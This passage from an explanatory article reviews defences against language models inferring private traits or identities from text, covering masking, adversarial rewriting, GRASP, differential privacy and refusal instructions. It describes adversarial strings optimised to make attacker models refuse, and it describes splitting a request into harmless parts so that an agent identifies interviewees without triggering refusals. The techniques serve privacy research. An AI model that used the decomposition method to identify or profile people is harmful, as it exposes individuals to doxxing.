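| Rescriber, with vaguer wording | 12% |

Rescriber's figures exclude the 22% of comments in which it found nothing to change. Counting those as failures would lower its scores to about 19% and 9%, though it was designed to remove stated details, not to prevent inference.

One comment, supposedly by a taxi driver, said people showed more respect for "driving them around". A participant changed this to giving people rides, which still pointed to the job. ChatGPT changed it to "interacting with them", which hid the job. ChatGPT did worse with a comment about the ghost of an executed monarch in Munich's Residenz. It called the building "a famous palace" but kept the monarch, and the model still inferred Munich. A participant prevented the inference by writing about an executed man at a "local ghost story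 spot".

The researchers examined 124 of the participants' rewrites more closely. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and blocked the inference in 37% of cases, while replacing a detail with something more general worked in 67%. Both rates probably overstate how often the strategies work, because the researchers tried to pick equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites. The comparison still suggests that rewording a text does little if the facts stay the same.

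Outside a survey, nobody tells people which trait their writing reveals. If they noticed 48% of the risks and blocked 28% of those, they would prevent only about 13% of the inferences. Careful writing also does not remove other clues. Paleka and colleagues' agent worked out one volunteer's address from a family email domain, which abbreviated the street name and included the house number. It could also infer time zones from the records that programmers create when they save changes to their code.

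### Removing names and places

Organisations that publish interviews or chat logs often use software to find and mask names, places and similar details. According to *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), data protection rules, such as the American rules on health records, have traditionally focused on this kind of masking.

In 2023, Staab and colleagues tested anonymisation by using a commercial Microsoft tool to remove every place, organisation, date, age and number it detected in the Reddit comments in their dataset, along with words such as "husband". GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%, which is still high for text without place names.

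The masking software worked best where the writer had nearly stated the trait. It lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 41 percentage points on the easiest labels, but by only 14 on labels that took more reasoning. The software looks for particular kinds of words, such as place names, so it can miss a phrase like "hook turn" that hints at a location without naming it.

Masking also does little to stop an agent from naming the writer. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, created 822 invented interviews from public facts about real people, so that they knew the right answers. They tested defences on 143 interviews in which at least one of their 12 model set-ups had identified the person. Masking names lowered the average success rate from 75% to 62%, and at least one set-up still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. The masking changed only 0.42% of the characters, so most of the clues remained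 in the text.

### Rewriting with a language model

Language models can find clues that masking software misses, because they can make the same inferences as an attacker. The usual method, adversarial anonymisation, works in a loop:

1. A model tries to infer the writer's traits and explains which clues it used.
2. A model rewrites the text to remove those clues.
3. The process repeats until the first step finds nothing more or reaches a set limit.

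If the loop runs on a company's servers, the writer has to send the company the text she wants to protect. To avoid this, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh's *GRASP* (2026) trains a small model that can run on a person's own computer. They compared it with other methods on 723 comments from SynthPAI, the collection of invented profiles. A separate model tried to infer the traits and rated, from 0 to 1, how much of the meaning each rewrite kept.

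| Version of the text | Traits inferred correctly | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 1.00 |
| Names and places masked | 61% | 0.94 |
| Rewritten with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 0.76 |
| GRASP, best overall score | 26% | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private version | 20% | 0.42 |

The most private version prevented about two-thirds of the correct inferences but lost more than half of the meaning. On 500 harder texts, where the clues were more deeply embedded, 33% of the traits could still be inferred and its score for preserving meaning fell to 0.36.

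Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh combine privacy and usefulness in a single score:

overall score = relative fall in correct inferences − relative loss of usefulness

GRASP's best version scores 0.40, compared with 0.29 for Claude. But usefulness is the average of meaning, readability and freedom from invented content, and both models wrote very readable text, which raised their scores. If only meaning counted, GRASP would score 0.19 and Claude 0.17, while GRASP's most private version would drop to 0.11. Which tool is better depends on how much meaning the writer is willing to lose.

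The results also differ by trait. The most private version cut correct guesses about location from 47% to 5%, but correct guesses about income only from 56% to 54%. There are only a few income brackets, so an attacker can often guess the right one even from a text with few clues.

A problem during GRASP's training suggests the protection may not last. When the scoring penalised only correct guesses, the small model learned to disguise clues just enough to mislead the attacker used in training, and a stronger attacker recovered them. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh fixed this by penalising every confident guess, right or wrong. But posts can stay online for decades, and a rewrite that defeats today's models could still contain clues that a later model can use.

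Rewriting is least useful when the revealing detail is the point of the message. The woman with epilepsy could ask a tool to remove the mention of strobe lights from a concert review. But if she wants advice about living with seizures, she can't hide the illness and still get an answer.

Tools for publishing interviews face the same trade-off. When Wen and Li paraphrased their masked interviews, the average success rate fell from 62% to 46%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced it to 34%, but the false details would make an interview unreliable as research. Several models also detected the contradictions and discounted them as transcription errors. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li and Li, 2026) reports modest progress on real interviews. Its tool masks revealing passages, then reconstructs them with safer wording. It kept 6.4 percentage points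 more of the useful content than an earlier language-model tool, with similar protection against agents that search the web.

### "Stop Tracking Me!"

The defence that Yan and colleagues published in February 2026 combines rewriting with a trick that makes the attacker's model refuse to answer.

The rewriting part adds two kinds of guidance to the usual loop. The software measures which words a small model weights most heavily just before it guesses a trait, and another model explains step by step how someone could infer the trait and from which phrases. The rewriting model then changes those words and phrases, for up to five rounds.

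For the second part, the software adds a short string of characters to the text. It starts with a hand-written phrase, replaces pieces of it at random, and keeps a change if it makes a refusal more likely. The score for a string *s* is:

J(s) = log p(answer starts with "I") + 5 × log p(next word is "cannot" or "apologize", given "I")

The software needs access to the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. The researchers had this access for open models but not for GPT-4o or Gemini, so they tested only the rewriting part on those two.

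| Attacker's model | No defence | Rewriting | Rewriting and added string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 56% | 21% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 27% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 24% | Not tested |

These figures are for the 2023 study's invented examples, rewritten by GPT-4o. When GPT-4o was also the attacker, an older rewriting method did about as well (26%). The new method had a clearer advantage on real Reddit comments the team collected. It reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 79% to 30%, while the older method reduced it to 41%.

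The near-zero results overstate the protection, because they count every refusal as a failure for the attacker. An attacker could guess at random after a refusal, which would raise the success rate to between 13% and 16%. Attackers could also clean the text first. When the researchers had GPT-4o remove anything that looked odd, and the added string was the only defence, accuracy rose to 24% on one Llama model and 34% on another. That was still well below the 54% and 57% without any defence.

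An attacker can also switch to another model. The strings often worked on models they hadn't been optimised for, but the tests covered only small open models. Users would also have to put up with a strange string in every post, and the string wouldn't stop a human reader from drawing the same conclusion.

Some models answered despite the string, so the researchers looked for strings that would make those models answer wrongly, such as "male" for a woman. Rewriting the text can also lead to a wrong guess. In one example, a "bloke in Montreal" who loved James Bond films became "a person in a city" who loved famous movies, and the model's guess changed from male to female. The study counts this as a success because the guess is wrong. But a wrong guess might still harm the writer, for example if the model inferred an illness and an employer believed it.

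### Why differential privacy solves a different problem

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one person's data, so it leaves general patterns intact. The standard example is a study that links smoking to cancer.

Suppose a study follows 5,000 smokers and 750 of them, or 15%, get lung cancer. Before publishing the count, the researchers add random noise with a typical size of 1/ε, which is about 10 people, or 0.2 percentage points, if ε is 0.1. Readers can learn very little about whether a particular smoker took part or became ill. But an insurer can still see that about 15% of smokers get lung cancer, and charge more to a smoker who was never in the study.

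The insurer needs only the study's general finding and the fact that the man smokes, which he may have mentioned online, so keeping his data out of the study would not have helped him. Differential privacy is designed to allow this inference, because a method that hid the link between smoking and cancer would defeat the purpose of the research.

For the same reason, a language model trained with differential privacy could still connect the woman's posts about strobe lights with epilepsy. But the noise can hide a pattern that only a few people show. If the study had included 20 smokers, an error of 10 people would have made the result useless. Differential privacy may therefore weaken inferences about very rare traits, but it would also make the model less helpful to people who have them.

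A writer can also apply differential privacy to her own text by having software change its words at random before anyone else sees it. This protects her because the method now hides her own text. But a strong guarantee requires so much random change that the text may no longer be worth reading.

### Getting models to refuse

In 2023, models rarely refused to profile people. Staab and colleagues found refusal rates between 0% and 10.7%, depending on the company. Google's models had the highest rate, but many of their refusals involved comments about subjects such as domestic violence, which may have set off an unrelated safety filter.

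Explicitly instructing a model not to identify anyone can help. When Wen and Li did this, the average rate of successful identification fell from 75% to 22%, the largest drop of any defence they tried. Two set-ups stopped naming people altogether. The instruction had little effect on others, and Llama 4 Maverick named the right person slightly more often than before.

A model can also withhold a name and still reveal who someone is. In 58% of the answers that withheld the name, the model described the person in detail, for example by occupation and employer. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a name under the instruction, but its searches had found the right name in 62% of the interviews. Anyone who can read the search results can therefore find the name missing from the answer.

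The instruction works only if the person running the model chooses to include it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without a company watching, and leave such instructions out. Two of the five most successful set-ups in Wen and Li's main test used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. The phone app built by Radway and colleagues also used open-weight models, so no AI company could refuse its requests.

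Even a company that controls its model has trouble deciding what to refuse, because many harmful requests can also be made for legitimate reasons. For example, a patient might ask about herself what the manager asked about an applicant. The rewriting tools also have to infer a writer's traits in order to hide them, so a model that refused all such inferences would block one of the better defences against harmful ones.

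An attacker can also split a request into harmless-looking parts. Wen and Li tried this on real interviews that Anthropic had published. They first asked what kinds of public work someone in the interviewee's profession would produce, then extracted the relevant details from the transcript, and finally searched for matching works. They never asked for a name, so the method avoided refusals. A researcher looking for related publications might make the same requests.

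### Limits on collection, permissions and use

The remaining protections are meant to keep data away from whoever would analyse it, or to restrict what they may do with it. Of these, people encounter phone permissions most often.

After seeing what the app built by Radway and colleagues had inferred, participants were less comfortable sharing their photos, calendars, location and contacts, with the largest drop for photos. At the end, 52% said they would change what they let apps access, and 28% said they would not. These are only stated intentions, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

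Granting access to only a few photos may protect people less than they expect, because the app needed only ten, although it selected revealing ones. A careful user could share less revealing photos, but she would have to recognise what each photo reveals, and the survey on rewriting suggests that people do this poorly with text.

Radway and colleagues suggest that before people grant an app access, phones should warn them what the app could infer. They also propose that phones flag sensitive new photos, such as a picture of a medical bill, and record which photos each app opens. These are sensible ideas, but nobody has shown that they reduce inference. Frequent warnings could also teach people to dismiss them without reading.

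Limits on use would let a company keep data for the purpose people expected while banning other inferences from it. This fits what Monteiro and colleagues found: ChatGPT users were more comfortable with inferences that improved their chats than with ones that advertisers used. Company rules often fail to limit inferences from data that people have agreed to share. Google's AI policy, as Radway and colleagues note, bars the use of personal data without legally required consent, but an app's users have already consented to share their photos. An explicit ban on sensitive inferences would fix this in the written rules, but there is little evidence on how well such bans work.

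Limits on collection are easier to defend, because nobody can misuse data that a company never gathered. In 2025, soon after the Federal Trade Commission acted against the location broker Gravy Analytics, hackers stole terabytes of its data, which came from thousands of apps, including Tinder and several pregnancy trackers. A rule about how Gravy Analytics used its data would not have restrained the hackers. But collection limits also restrict what apps can do. For example, a map app can't give directions from a user's current location without access to it.

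Collection limits are hardest to apply to public posts. In its report on the Hacker News study, the technology news site The Decoder says that websites can restrict access to user data or try to detect automated copying, though it adds that effective countermeasures are hard to find. A site may detect a program that downloads a million profiles, but an agent that reads one person's posts can look much like any other visitor.
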